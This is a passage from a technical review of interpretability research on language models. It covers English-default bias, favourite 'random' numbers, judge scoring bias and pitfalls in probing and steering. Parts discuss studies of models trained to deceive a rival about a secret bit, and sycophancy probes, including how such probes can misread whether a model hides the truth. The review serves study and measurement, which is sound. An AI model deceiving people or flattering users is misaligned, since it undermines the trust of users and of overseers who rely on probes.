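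Internal translation would also lose distinctions that English does not make. French has two common verbs for "to know", "savoir" for facts and "connaître" for people and places. A model that used only the English word as an intermediate step should sometimes confuse them, whereas one that used a concept could keep them apart. Wendler and colleagues suggest drawing on research about words that cover more than one concept, but they did not run such a test.

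The newest paper, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), questions the measurements. It compares the logit lens with other probes on the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One of the other probes does not use words. It fits a cluster to each language's hidden states at every layer, then calculates which cluster a new state most resembles. The logit lens found considerably more English than the clusters did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the models. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, both methods found little English.

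Each probe is biased toward a different answer. The clusters come from states sorted by the language of the input, so they tend to detect that language. The logit lens can only output words. A third method, the tuned lens, first converts each layer's states into the form the readout uses, and it also detected less English. But it is trained to match the final output, so it may hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot decide which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

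The dispute also has limited bearing on the output bias. Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens on Llama 3 8B and found that English words dominated the middle layers both when replies stayed in the right language and when they switched. The two cases differed only in the last few layers, where the target language overtook English in the first case but not in the second. English in the middle layers therefore cannot by itself explain why some replies switch.

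Tamo and colleagues came to a similar view by retraining only the last two layers of Qwen3 32B on about 2,000 examples. With English instructions, the share of MMLU answers in the question's language rose from 8% to 99.6% on subjects absent from the training examples. When they retrained randomly chosen layers instead, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

### Regions where small changes fade

All of these probes sort hidden states by language or by word. Another approach is to define the regions by what the later layers do to a hidden state.

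Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final hidden state had moved. For unrelated prompts, the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable regions. In untrained models the change was nearly even throughout, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Because they measured the effect at the end of the model, a stable region is roughly a set of states that lead to the same output.

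Chytas and Singh suggest that the clusters they found for subjects such as Gandalf's world form because the layers act like one contracting map applied repeatedly. A contracting map brings any two points closer together. If each application reduced distances by a fifth, ten applications would shrink them to about a tenth, and all the points would approach a single one, the attractor. But they fitted a separate map for each concept, with a large matrix of adjustable numbers, so a good fit is weak evidence that the layers work this way. In practice they estimate an attractor by averaging hidden states, which makes it the centre of a cluster. Natural languages formed such clusters at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, and English formed two, one for each of two datasets with different styles.

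Finlayson and colleagues measure the stretching and squeezing itself. They begin with a hidden state x and a direction u of length one at right angles to it, and draw a circle through x around the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one. At θ = 0° the point on the circle is x itself, and at 90° it lies entirely along u. Every point has the same length as x, which avoids a problem with straight lines, where distant points become so long that the layers barely alter them.

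The researchers then run every point through a block of layers, f, and measure how fast the result moves as the angle changes:

speed(θ) = ‖ d f(γ(θ)) / dθ ‖

Suppose points one degree apart on the circle are mapped to points 0.2 units apart near x, 1.5 units apart at 40° and 0.3 units apart at 70°. The small distances near x and at 70° mark two basins, and the large distance at 40° marks the barrier between them. Unlike a stable region, a basin measured over a few middle layers does not depend on the model's output.

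To test whether any vectors would produce this pattern in any network, Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial hidden states with the same average and correlations as real ones. Pairs of artificial states mostly shared one basin, while pairs of real states had a barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.996 in the three models tested.

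The artificial states also provide evidence of error correction. Real hidden states usually grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones shrank at many layers. A layer can shorten a state only if its update points partly against that state, which is unlikely by chance in thousands of dimensions. After several more layers, the artificial states grew at nearly the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues infer that the layers push unnatural states back towards the region of real text, which could explain why models still write coherently after steering. This evidence is indirect, since two states can grow at the same rate and still be far apart.

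### The English, Chinese and Greek basins

Finlayson and colleagues used differences between the mean layer-16 hidden states of Wikipedia articles to get directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. They replaced the circle with a sphere that followed both directions, and mapped how much layers 16 to 19 of Llama stretched each part of it. The maps showed three basins, the largest for English, and each hidden state lay in the basin of its own language. The barriers between the basins formed a T, with English on one side of the bar and Chinese and Greek on the other. The researchers interpreted this as a hierarchy that separates English from everything else.

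They also used the basins to set the strength of steering. They steered hidden states of English text towards Chinese and recorded whether the model's most likely next token was Chinese. One method added the full difference between the language averages. Another used a single strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia examples. The new method chose a strength for each hidden state that moved it to the slowest point of the next basin. The last row of the table shows the result of searching for the best strength for every example, which no practical method could do.

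| Strength of steering | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Other languages, Wikipedia | Other languages, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, fixed | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best for each example | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

(The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.)

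On Wikipedia, tuning accounted for most of the improvement over the untuned method, and the basins added one percentage point. On other web text, the basins added about three points, which suggests that a strength based on basins transfers better to new material. It also needs tuning only as a fallback, in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

The comparison leaves out a simpler way to adapt the strength, which is to reset each state's projection to the Chinese average. This also pushes each state by a different amount. If it worked as well, the gain would come from adapting the strength, and the basins would be unnecessary. The experiment also pushes English text into Chinese, whereas the bias is toward English.

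### Does a larger basin mean more English?

Nobody has shown that models default to English because the English basin is the largest and a hidden state is therefore more likely to fall into it. Finlayson and colleagues judged the sizes by eye from six maps, two for each language. Each map is a two-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional space, so a basin that looks wide in one slice may be narrow in others. Greek and Chinese also have their own scripts, and languages that share an alphabet with English, such as French or Spanish, might not have separate basins at all.

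The closest existing measurement comes from Schut and colleagues, who mixed the hidden states of the same question in two languages, such as "the capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch. Across these mixtures, the models generally stayed accurate and were more likely to answer in English than in the other language. This is consistent with a larger English region, but they did not look for barriers or compare the results with how often each model drifts into English in ordinary use.

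The two versions of Llama 3 8B that Nie and colleagues tested would suit a direct test, because the rate of switching differs so much between languages and between the two versions.

1. Take matching prompts in English and another language, and draw the circle through their two hidden states at a middle layer.
2. Find the barrier between them and calculate the share of the arc that belongs to English:

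   English share = (angle from the English state to the barrier) / (angle between the two states)

If the English state and the other language's state are 60° apart and the barrier is 42° from the English one, the English share is 0.7. A separate set of prompts can measure how often the model switches from that language to English. The remaining checks are whether the model switches more often in languages with a higher English share, and whether that share falls in the multilingual version.

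A correlation across languages would not show that small basins cause frequent switching, because languages with little training data could have both without one causing the other. Researchers should therefore also check, within each language, whether the prompts closest to the barrier are the ones that drift. If closeness to the barrier causes drift, moving those prompts' internal states away from it should reduce the drift more than equally large moves in random directions. Qwen2 is another useful test case, because it should have an unusually large Chinese basin after its training to forget.

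When Tamo and colleagues retrained the last two layers of Qwen3 32B, the English default almost disappeared, even though the earlier layers were unchanged. Any basins in the middle layers therefore kept the same size, at least until the model began to write. A large English basin might still make the last layers' task harder, but it does not determine the language of the reply.

Measuring basins through to the final layer would include the part of the model where replies go wrong. But at that layer, the barrier between English and Chinese would just be the point where the model's next word changes from one language to the other, so the size of the English basin would restate the bias rather than explain it.

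## Numbers: skewed samples and curved representations

A language model asked many times for a random number between 1 and 10 should give each number equally often, but models' answers are heavily skewed. Numbers also form a scale, so they are a good test of explanations based on curves in representation space instead of single directions.

### Favourite numbers

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times, in seven languages. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, three of the models, including GPT-4o mini, chose 7 about 80% of the time. People favor 7 too, but less strongly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites older surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 from the digits 0 to 9.

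Counts of sampled answers mix the model's own probabilities with the effect of the sampling settings. Ansari avoided this by computing the probability of every possible answer directly:

P(n) = P(the tokens that spell n) × P(the model then stops)

The second factor matters because "1" is also the beginning of "17". Ansari then measured how far the answers were from uniform, using the total variation distance:

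TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

N is the size of the range, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely.

Instruction tuning increased this distance in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance for Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum, because the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 1.000. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform choice would, while tuned models almost never chose them. Tuned models also avoided the two ends of the range, which base models already chose less often than other numbers. The prompts for base models included two sample questions with answers and those for tuned models did not, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

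The most likely answer depends on the range. In most tuned models, it was 3 for ranges up to 5 and 7 for ranges up to 10. Above 10, the tuned models did not share a most likely answer, though 42 was the most common one for numbers up to 100. Tuning raised the probability of 17 in ten pairs and lowered it in five.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in newer models. When asked for a random digit, OLMo 3 7B Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. Changing the sampling settings did not fix the problem. But when the researchers put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could convert it into a sample from a uniform or normal distribution. The models could use the distributions and do the arithmetic, but could not generate the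 randomness themselves.

Skewed sampling can matter in practice. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. An attacker who knows a guard's habits would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, but 96.6 to 99.9% of the time against the Gemini models.

### When a judge has a favourite score

A judge's scores can shift with irrelevant cues, but they can also lean towards certain numbers whatever the answer contains. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether the second problem comes from the same preferences as skewed random numbers. They asked five judges for random numbers on the scoring scale, after giving them the instructions for the scoring task, and computed a correction for each score y:

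B(y) = log(uniform probability of y) − log(probability of y as a "random" number)

They then added λB(y) to the logit for y when the model scored real texts, and chose the strength λ using examples that people had scored. If a judge picks 5 half the time when asked for a random number from 0 to 5, the correction for 5 is log((1/6) / (1/2)) = −1.1, which at full strength divides the weight on 5 by three before the probabilities are normalized.

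The correction brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings on three of four tasks. When the judges rated how similar two sentences were, the average rank correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.72. Most of this gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four judges rose only from about 0.75 to 0.78. The other two tasks that improved, rating summaries and judging whether sentences are related, gained 0.04 and 0.05.

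The correction made little difference on the fourth task, rating the helpfulness of chatbot replies from 0 to 4. Most of the judges gave too many 3s, but they did not favour 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction made 3s even more likely. A preference for certain numbers therefore explains part of the bias in some judges' scores. The correction changes only the logits, so it does not show where in the model the preference arises.

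### Curves for the mean and the spread

The most detailed evidence about how models internally represent distributions over numbers comes from a task they do well. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Llama has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities show the whole distribution. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution the numbers were drawn from.

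Llama can therefore spread its probability accurately when it has examples to follow, whereas the models that Gu and colleagues tested failed when they had only a description. (The Llama models had no instruction tuning, which may also have helped.)

Sarfati and colleagues then looked at the hidden states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean of the lists from 300 to 700 and kept the spread fixed, the hidden states fell along a smooth curve. Varying the spread at a fixed mean produced a second curve, at right angles to the first. They call these curves belief manifolds, where a "belief" is the distribution the model has inferred from the list.

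A set of probes identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last one tested. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve. As the curve bends, the direction that corresponds to a larger mean changes, so no single direction works for the whole range.

The bend also affects steering. Steering with a difference in means moves a hidden state in a straight line, so adding half the difference between the average hidden states for 300 and 700 should turn a mean of 300 into a mean of 500. The alternative is to move the hidden state along a smooth curve through the averages for 300, 350, 400 and so on.

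A quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) shows the difference between moving in a straight line and moving along the arc. The midpoint of the line is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre of the circle, while the midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), which is 1 from the centre. If the angle represented the mean and the distance from the centre represented how narrow the distribution is, the midpoint of the line would give the right mean but too wide a spread.

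Sarfati and colleagues found the same kind of error. Steering in a straight line to a mean of 500 made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value of 100. However, they could not predict the hidden states for new combinations of mean and spread by adding positions on the two curves, so the model does not represent the two quantities independently.

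### Fitting one curve to hidden states and another to outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, for example, what day is four days after Monday, and how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older.

1. They averaged the layer-28 hidden states of all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages.
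2. They did the same with the model's output distributions, which gave a second curve. To measure the distance between two distributions p and q, they used the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.
3. They steered from one answer to another, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.
4. They then worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would make the outputs follow the second curve, and checked whether those states lay on the first.

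In the table, the match in distances is the correlation between distances in hidden states and distances along the output curve. The recovered curve is the result of the fourth step, and a value of 1 would mean a perfect match with the curve in the hidden states. Each cell gives the figure for a straight line in brackets.

| Task | Match in distances | Straying of outputs | Recovered curve |
|---|---|---|---|
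| Weekdays | 0.99 (0.89) | 0.34 (0.93) | 0.77 (0.42) |
| Months | 0.89 (0.53) | 0.36 (1.09) | 0.75 (0.32) |
| Letters | 0.999 (0.71) | 2.42 (6.95) | 0.78 (0.23) |
| Ages | 0.999 (0.36) | 5.21 (13.49) | 0.47 (0.24) |

Steering along the curve moved the answer through the values in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made the answer jump between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes made an unrelated token more likely than any day or month. The jumps resemble the barriers between basins, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not look for basins. They conclude that the geometry of the hidden states shapes the model's behaviour.

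### Does the match follow from the readout?

Some of the match between hidden states and outputs follows by definition, because Sarfati and colleagues define a point on their last-layer manifold by the distribution that the readout produces from it. They also ran their steering experiment on last-layer states. Only the rescaling and the readout come after that layer, so the result provides little evidence about how the model computes a distribution.

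The readout does not make the curve inevitable, though. Suppose the model's outputs were perfect bell curves with the same spread σ, and the readout did nothing but take dot products. Halfway along the straight line, the logits for each number x would be the average of those at the two ends:

½ [ −(x − 300)² / 2σ² − (x − 700)² / 2σ² ] = −(x − 500)² / 2σ² + constant

This is a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the same spread, so straight-line steering would have worked. The steering's failure must come from the rescaling before the readout or from differences between the model's outputs and perfect bell curves, perhaps in the tails. The bend is a real property of the model, but it may matter only in the last step.

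The forward test by Wurgaft and colleagues has a similar weakness. The curve from Tuesday to Thursday passes through the average hidden state for Wednesday. That average comes from questions whose answer is Wednesday, so inserting it late in the model will usually produce "Wednesday". The straight line misses this state. Steering along the curve works better partly because it reuses hidden states that already led to the desired outputs.

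The backward test is more informative because it starts from the outputs. But the researchers searched only within 32 dimensions of the subspace they had used to fit the first curve, which ruled out many other solutions. Even so, the match for ages was only 0.47.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs in their tasks are the concepts themselves, so they directly display the concepts' geometry. A harder test would fit the curve for ages at an earlier layer, using text that mentions ages without asking for one. If moving the model's activations along that curve changed answers that are not ages, such as whether Bob is old enough to vote, the curve would be part of the model's reasoning and not just a reflection of its answer.

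### How word statistics produce curves

Hidden states and outputs may also match because both reflect the same training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how text could produce such curves. Their theory starts from a table of how often words occur near each other, compared with what chance would predict:

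M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. Programs such as word2vec learn vectors that capture the strongest patterns in this table. Karkada and colleagues observed that for months, the entries depend almost entirely on the time between them, so January and March are related in much the same way as June and August. They proved that the strongest patterns in such a table are waves, which give the month at position x the vector

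(a₁ cos k₁x, a₁ sin k₁x, a₂ cos k₂x, a₂ sin k₂x, …)

The first two numbers draw a circle. The others add faster waves, which appear as ripples because their sizes shrink:

a_n is proportional to 1 / √(1 + s²k_n²)

where k_n is the frequency of the wave and s is the distance over which words still tend to occur together. A sequence with two ends, such as the years of history, gives an open curve instead of a circle.

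The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a large language model. They were also robust to missing data. When the researchers deleted the entries for every pair of months from the table, the month vectors (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their links to the months were enough to produce the circle.

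The proofs cover only word vectors, which do not change with context, and the experiments use dates and places rather than plain numbers. Training text also cannot be the whole explanation. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model sequences of unrelated words that followed paths on an invented 5-by-5 grid, which the model could not have learned in training. Its hidden states and outputs both took on the shape of the grid, and the distances between hidden states had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances between outputs.

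In its present form, the theory also cannot explain favourite numbers, because it assumes that no position on the scale is special. A preference for 7 or 42 breaks that assumption, so it must come from something else in the text or from later training. The text may contain people's own "random" choices, along with jokes about 42, which a popular science-fiction novel made famous as the answer to the meaning of life. Raw frequency does not explain the preference, since 1 is the most common leading digit in ordinary text but, as Coronado-Blázquez points out, models almost never choose it.

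### Numbers as quantities and as strings of digits

A curve ordered by size also leaves out how a number is written. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of whole numbers were. The answers fitted a blend of numerical distance on a logarithmic scale and edit distance, which is the number of digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other.

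The two measures can differ sharply. 199 and 200 are neighbours in size but differ in all three digits, while 199 and 999 differ in only one. The models' hidden states also contained traces of the same blend. Context that made clear whether the digits were a quantity or a string reduced the blend but did not eliminate it, and the confusion also appeared in a realistic decision task.

This matters for the search for favourite numbers because some preferences depend on digits rather than size. Multiples of 10 are spread evenly along the number line, so no single stretch of a curve ordered by size could contain them all. A model that avoids them must use other information, such as the final zero. The faster ripples in a curve could in principle carry this information, but neither Marjieh and colleagues nor Karkada and colleagues tested whether they do.

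### Has anyone traced the favourites to a region?

Nobody has yet traced the favourite numbers to a region of representation space. The belief manifolds describe distributions that Llama inferred correctly from examples, and manifold steering used questions that have right answers. Neither study tested how a model chooses a number for itself.

Researchers could connect the skewed samples to the curved representations by giving a model lists of evenly distributed numbers and recording its hidden states at a middle layer. They could then move the hidden state for "give me a random number" towards the average of those states. If the model then chose numbers more evenly, and moves of the same size towards states from other lists did not have this effect, the position of the original state would help explain the bias.

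*Benford's Curse* (2025) traced language models' tendency to produce low digits such as 1 mainly to the feed-forward blocks in later layers. The neurons there that respond most selectively to 1 are more selective than those that respond most selectively to 7. This cannot explain why models asked for a random number choose 7 and avoid 1.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) is the closest attempt to explain the favourites themselves. It searches for single neurons that change a model's choice. A neuron is one number inside a feed-forward block. The block multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the hidden state, so changing a neuron moves the hidden state along one direction.

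When Qwen3 4B was asked in new wordings for a number between 1 and 40, setting one late-layer neuron to zero raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. Doing the same to 100 random neurons, one at a time, raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. Huang and Liu found similar neurons in two related models, but no single neuron met their criteria in Qwen3 14B or GPT-OSS 20B.

In one example with numbers up to 30, increasing the neuron's value changed the answer from 17 to 15. The researchers stopped the edit before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 in both cases, so the edit must have affected the second digit through stored internal states. They traced part of this effect through a later attention layer.

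These results show that the neuron can influence the choice, but not that it creates the preference for 17. For numbers up to 40, its normal activity makes 17 less likely. For numbers up to 30, where 17 was already the favourite, Huang and Liu kept only candidate neurons that they could set to zero without changing the favourite, so the model's preference in that range must have another source.

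## How to tell an internal region from a restatement of the outputs

A region defined by a model's answers will match those answers, whatever caused them. Huang and Liu found the neuron for 17 by searching for edits that changed a model's choice, so they selected it for its link with the output. Other researchers started from word pairs, party membership or the language of an article, none of which depends on a model's biased answers.

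| Case | What sorted the examples | Label source |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in word vectors | Word pairs such as she–he | Inputs |
| Biased judges | The presence of a cue, then a change of at least two points in the score | Inputs and outputs |
| Suggested answers | Whether the model followed the cue | Outputs |
| Assumed competence | Expert and novice sentences | Inputs |
| Stereotypes | Which answer the researchers put in the text | Inputs |
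| Partisan slant | A politician's party or voting record | Outside data |
| Default to English | The language of the text (directions) or how far later layers stretch the space (basins) | Inputs or the network's own dynamics |
| Numbers | The mean of a list, or the right answer to a question | Inputs |

The last two rows are less clear-cut than they look. Later layers determine where a basin ends, but Finlayson and colleagues still used the language of articles to choose which slices of the space to map. The right answer is a property of the question, but a good model also outputs it. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 95% of questions such as which month comes four months after May. Sorting these questions by right answer is therefore almost the same as sorting them by the model's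 output.

### Why sorting by answer always produces a direction

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B. The readout has a vector of weights for each, w_A and w_B, and w is the difference between them, w_A − w_B. If h is the final hidden state after rescaling, A's lead over B in logits is

z_A − z_B = h·w_A − h·w_B = h·w

The model therefore ranks A higher when h·w is positive and B higher when it is negative. Now sort many final hidden states by the model's answer and average each group. The dot product of an average with w is the average of the dot products, so

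(average h when A wins) · w > 0

(average h when B wins) · w < 0

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the difference in means, d, has a positive dot product with w. This is true of any model and any prompts that produce both answers, even if the model has no bias.

Suppose the hidden states are standard normal, meaning that each coordinate varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that w has length one. Then h·w is also standard normal. The positive half of a standard normal distribution averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the A group averages +0.80 along w and the B group averages −0.80. Both groups average 0 in every direction at right angles to w. The difference in means is therefore about 1.60 times w, and a probe along it separates the two answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

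The hidden states form a single round cloud, with no separate region for answer A, and the model chooses each answer half the time. Held-out examples would still confirm the result, because they come from the same distribution. Steering would also seem to give strong evidence for a region that causes answer A. Adding d to the states where B wins would switch 89% of them to A, while a push of the same length in a random direction, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, would switch about 1%.

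A biased model would give the same direction. If we shift the whole cloud by 0.5 along w, the model answers A 69% of the time. The group averages move to about +1.01 and −0.64, but the difference between them still points along w. The bias comes from the cloud's position, and sorting by answer doesn't show what caused that position.

### Labels that always agree

Taking labels from the inputs avoids this problem only if those labels sometimes differ from the outputs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe trained on those trials to detect the truth therefore gets the same labels as one trained to detect the required answer, and no one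 can tell from the data which of the two it has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With a rival, the two labels are always opposite. The same probe's scores on rival trials must therefore satisfy

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave the false answer on every rival trial in the test. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on these trials. One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But the same result is an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer, and a probe fitted on both kinds of trial detected the truth perfectly. (This second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.)

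Some of the bias studies have the same ambiguity. In the flipped and resisted pairs that Gupta and colleagues compared, the labels "followed the cue" and "answered wrongly" always coincide. They dropped all pairs in which the cue pointed to the right answer, and those pairs could have separated the two labels. If the direction represents cue-following, it should also be active when a cue leads the model from a wrong answer to the right one.

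Jayabahu also separated the meaning of an answer from the token that expresses it. Each prompt assigned random letters to 0 and 1, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model had to answer with the letter. Research on judges could similarly reverse the scoring scale in half the prompts, so that 1 is the best score. In those prompts, a direction that represents a poor answer would raise the number, while a direction that represents small numbers would still lower it.

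### Distance from the readout

The proof above applies to the final hidden state. Later layers can still transform an earlier state, so a direction that separates the answers there need not resemble w.

Haim and McNamee measured where hidden states shift from reflecting the input to reflecting the model's prediction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 144 questions about months. They built one set of steering vectors by grouping hidden states by the month in the question, and another by grouping the last token's hidden states by the month the model predicted. The question-based vectors had most of their effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the prediction-based vectors had most of theirs in the last third. On ordinary text, the angle between two tokens' hidden states also began to track the difference between their next-token predictions only in the later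 layers.

The split between the two sets of vectors comes partly from where the researchers applied them. They edited the question's month at its own token and the predicted month at the last token. Once the needed information has reached the last token, changing an earlier token has little effect, no matter how the vector was built. This problem does not affect the result for angles.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) matches each vector that a layer adds to the hidden state to the token readout vector closest to it. Because there are so many tokens, even a random direction has a best cosine of 0.143. In the model with detailed figures, the vectors in the first two thirds of the layers were no closer than a random direction. Those in the last third exceeded this baseline by only about 0.005, compared with about 0.1 for the final hidden state. But this method compares vectors with one token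 at a time, so it could miss vectors that line up with the difference between two answers.

A region in the first half of a model is unlikely to be a plain copy of the readout direction. Fuentes and Mueller measured competence at layers 10, 20 and 13 of their three models, all before the midpoint. Gupta and colleagues' signal peaked later, close to where Haim and McNamee's prediction vectors begin to work. But using an early layer is only a partial safeguard, because Lombardo and colleagues could predict some of a model's next tokens from near its first layers. Also, when states are grouped by answer, the groups will differ at any layer in whatever later leads to the answer, such as the model's uncertainty.

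### Removing the part that matches the readout

Another check is to remove the readout's direction from the region's direction and see what remains:

d' = d − (d·w / w·w) w

Adding d' at the final layer cannot change A's lead over B, except by changing the rescaling. If adding d' at a middle layer still changes the answer, the later layers must have processed it.

The result depends on removing the right w. It is tempting to remove the few directions that the readout amplifies most, but Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, shows that this can miss the difference between the likeliest answers. Suppose a change in the hidden state changes the logit of token i by δ_i. Two measures of its size are

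movement of the logits = (1/V) Σ (δ_i − δ_j)²

change in the prediction ≈ ½ Σ p_i p_j (δ_i − δ_j)²

Both sums run over all pairs of tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary and p is a token's probability. The first measure weights every pair equally, while the second puts almost all the weight on pairs of likely tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the".

Xu tested the 5% of directions that the readout amplifies least in ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In all ten, changes along these directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but changed the prediction several times as much on average. These directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading tokens, so researchers should remove the difference between the specific answers under study, whatever the model's size.

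A probe that still works after w is removed is weak evidence of a separate region, because removal also leaves behind anything correlated with w. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the readout uses only the first. The second is three times the first plus independent noise, where the first number and the noise are both standard normal. Deleting the first number removes everything the readout uses, but the sign of the second still matches the answer 90% of the time, so a new probe will find it. In one of Jayabahu's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the readout direction between the two answers and refitting the probe lowered its AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.997.

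The same example shows that d can restate the outputs even when its cosine with w is small. Sorting by answer alone gives a difference in means along (1, 3), whose cosine with the readout direction (1, 0) is only 0.32. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that readout vectors and probe weights measure hidden states, while a difference in means is a displacement between them. One can treat the two as the same kind of object only if the space is flat, and they argue that it is not. They propose instead that two states feeding the readout are close if they produce similar probabilities, which makes a map of final hidden states a map of the outputs.

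### Selection on the outcome

A study that labels examples by their inputs can still depend on the outputs if it uses them to choose which examples to keep. Suppose a cue changes hidden states at random, by a standard normal amount in every direction, so its average effect is zero. The researchers keep only the pairs in which the score fell enough, say those whose change along w is below −1. About 16% of the pairs qualify. Their average change is −1.53 along w and 0 in every direction perpendicular to it, so the researchers find a clear "bias direction" even though the cue has no consistent effect.

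Xu and colleagues selected pairs by the change in the judge's score. Most of their unfavourable cues lowered scores on average, so selection cannot account for the whole direction. The selection problem is greatest for cues that barely changed the average score, such as an emotional tone, because any pairs that lost two points must have been rare or offset by pairs that gained points. Averaging over all the cued pairs would avoid the problem, and comparing the result with the published directions would show how much selection had contributed.

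Selection can also put the harder questions in one group. Gupta and colleagues measured how much this matters in the base models with a control that left out the cue. For suggested answers, the questions alone predicted the tuned models' flips with an average AUROC of only 0.54, well below the figure with the cue, so the questions themselves explain little. For five other cues, adding the cue raised the average by only 0.03, so almost none of the predictive signal was specific to the cue.

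### New datasets, wording and tasks

Researchers often test a direction on new data, which rules out quirks of the original dataset. But this is a poor way to tell whether the direction only restates the outputs, because the readout uses the same weights for every prompt. A direction that represents only "answer B" will therefore work on any dataset where B is an answer.

A change of wording can also be too small to be informative. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) trained a sycophancy probe and applied it to new prompts without refitting. Averaged over a Llama and a Qwen model, its AUROC on close paraphrases was 1.000. When the user challenged an answer the model had already given, the AUROC fell to between 0.79 and 0.82, depending on the dataset. The probe still ranked replies fairly well, but its scores no longer had the same meaning, and accuracy at the original cutoff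 was only about 50%.

Transfer between tasks can also vary from model to model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes for sycophancy about facts and about opinions, then tested each on the other kind. The AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B and by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller drop in Gemma suggests that the two kinds share more of their representation there, but good transfer could also come from a shared feature of the replies, such as agreement.

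Refitting the probe for each new condition makes the comparison harder to interpret. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals. With a new probe for each variant, the AUROC for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For the variant with the lowest score, both probes were perfect on ally trials, so a check on familiar data would not have revealed that they disagreed on rival trials.

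The most useful transfer test changes the form of the answer. If a direction built from numerical scores also shifts yes-or-no judgements or written criticism, it must represent more than the tokens for low numbers.

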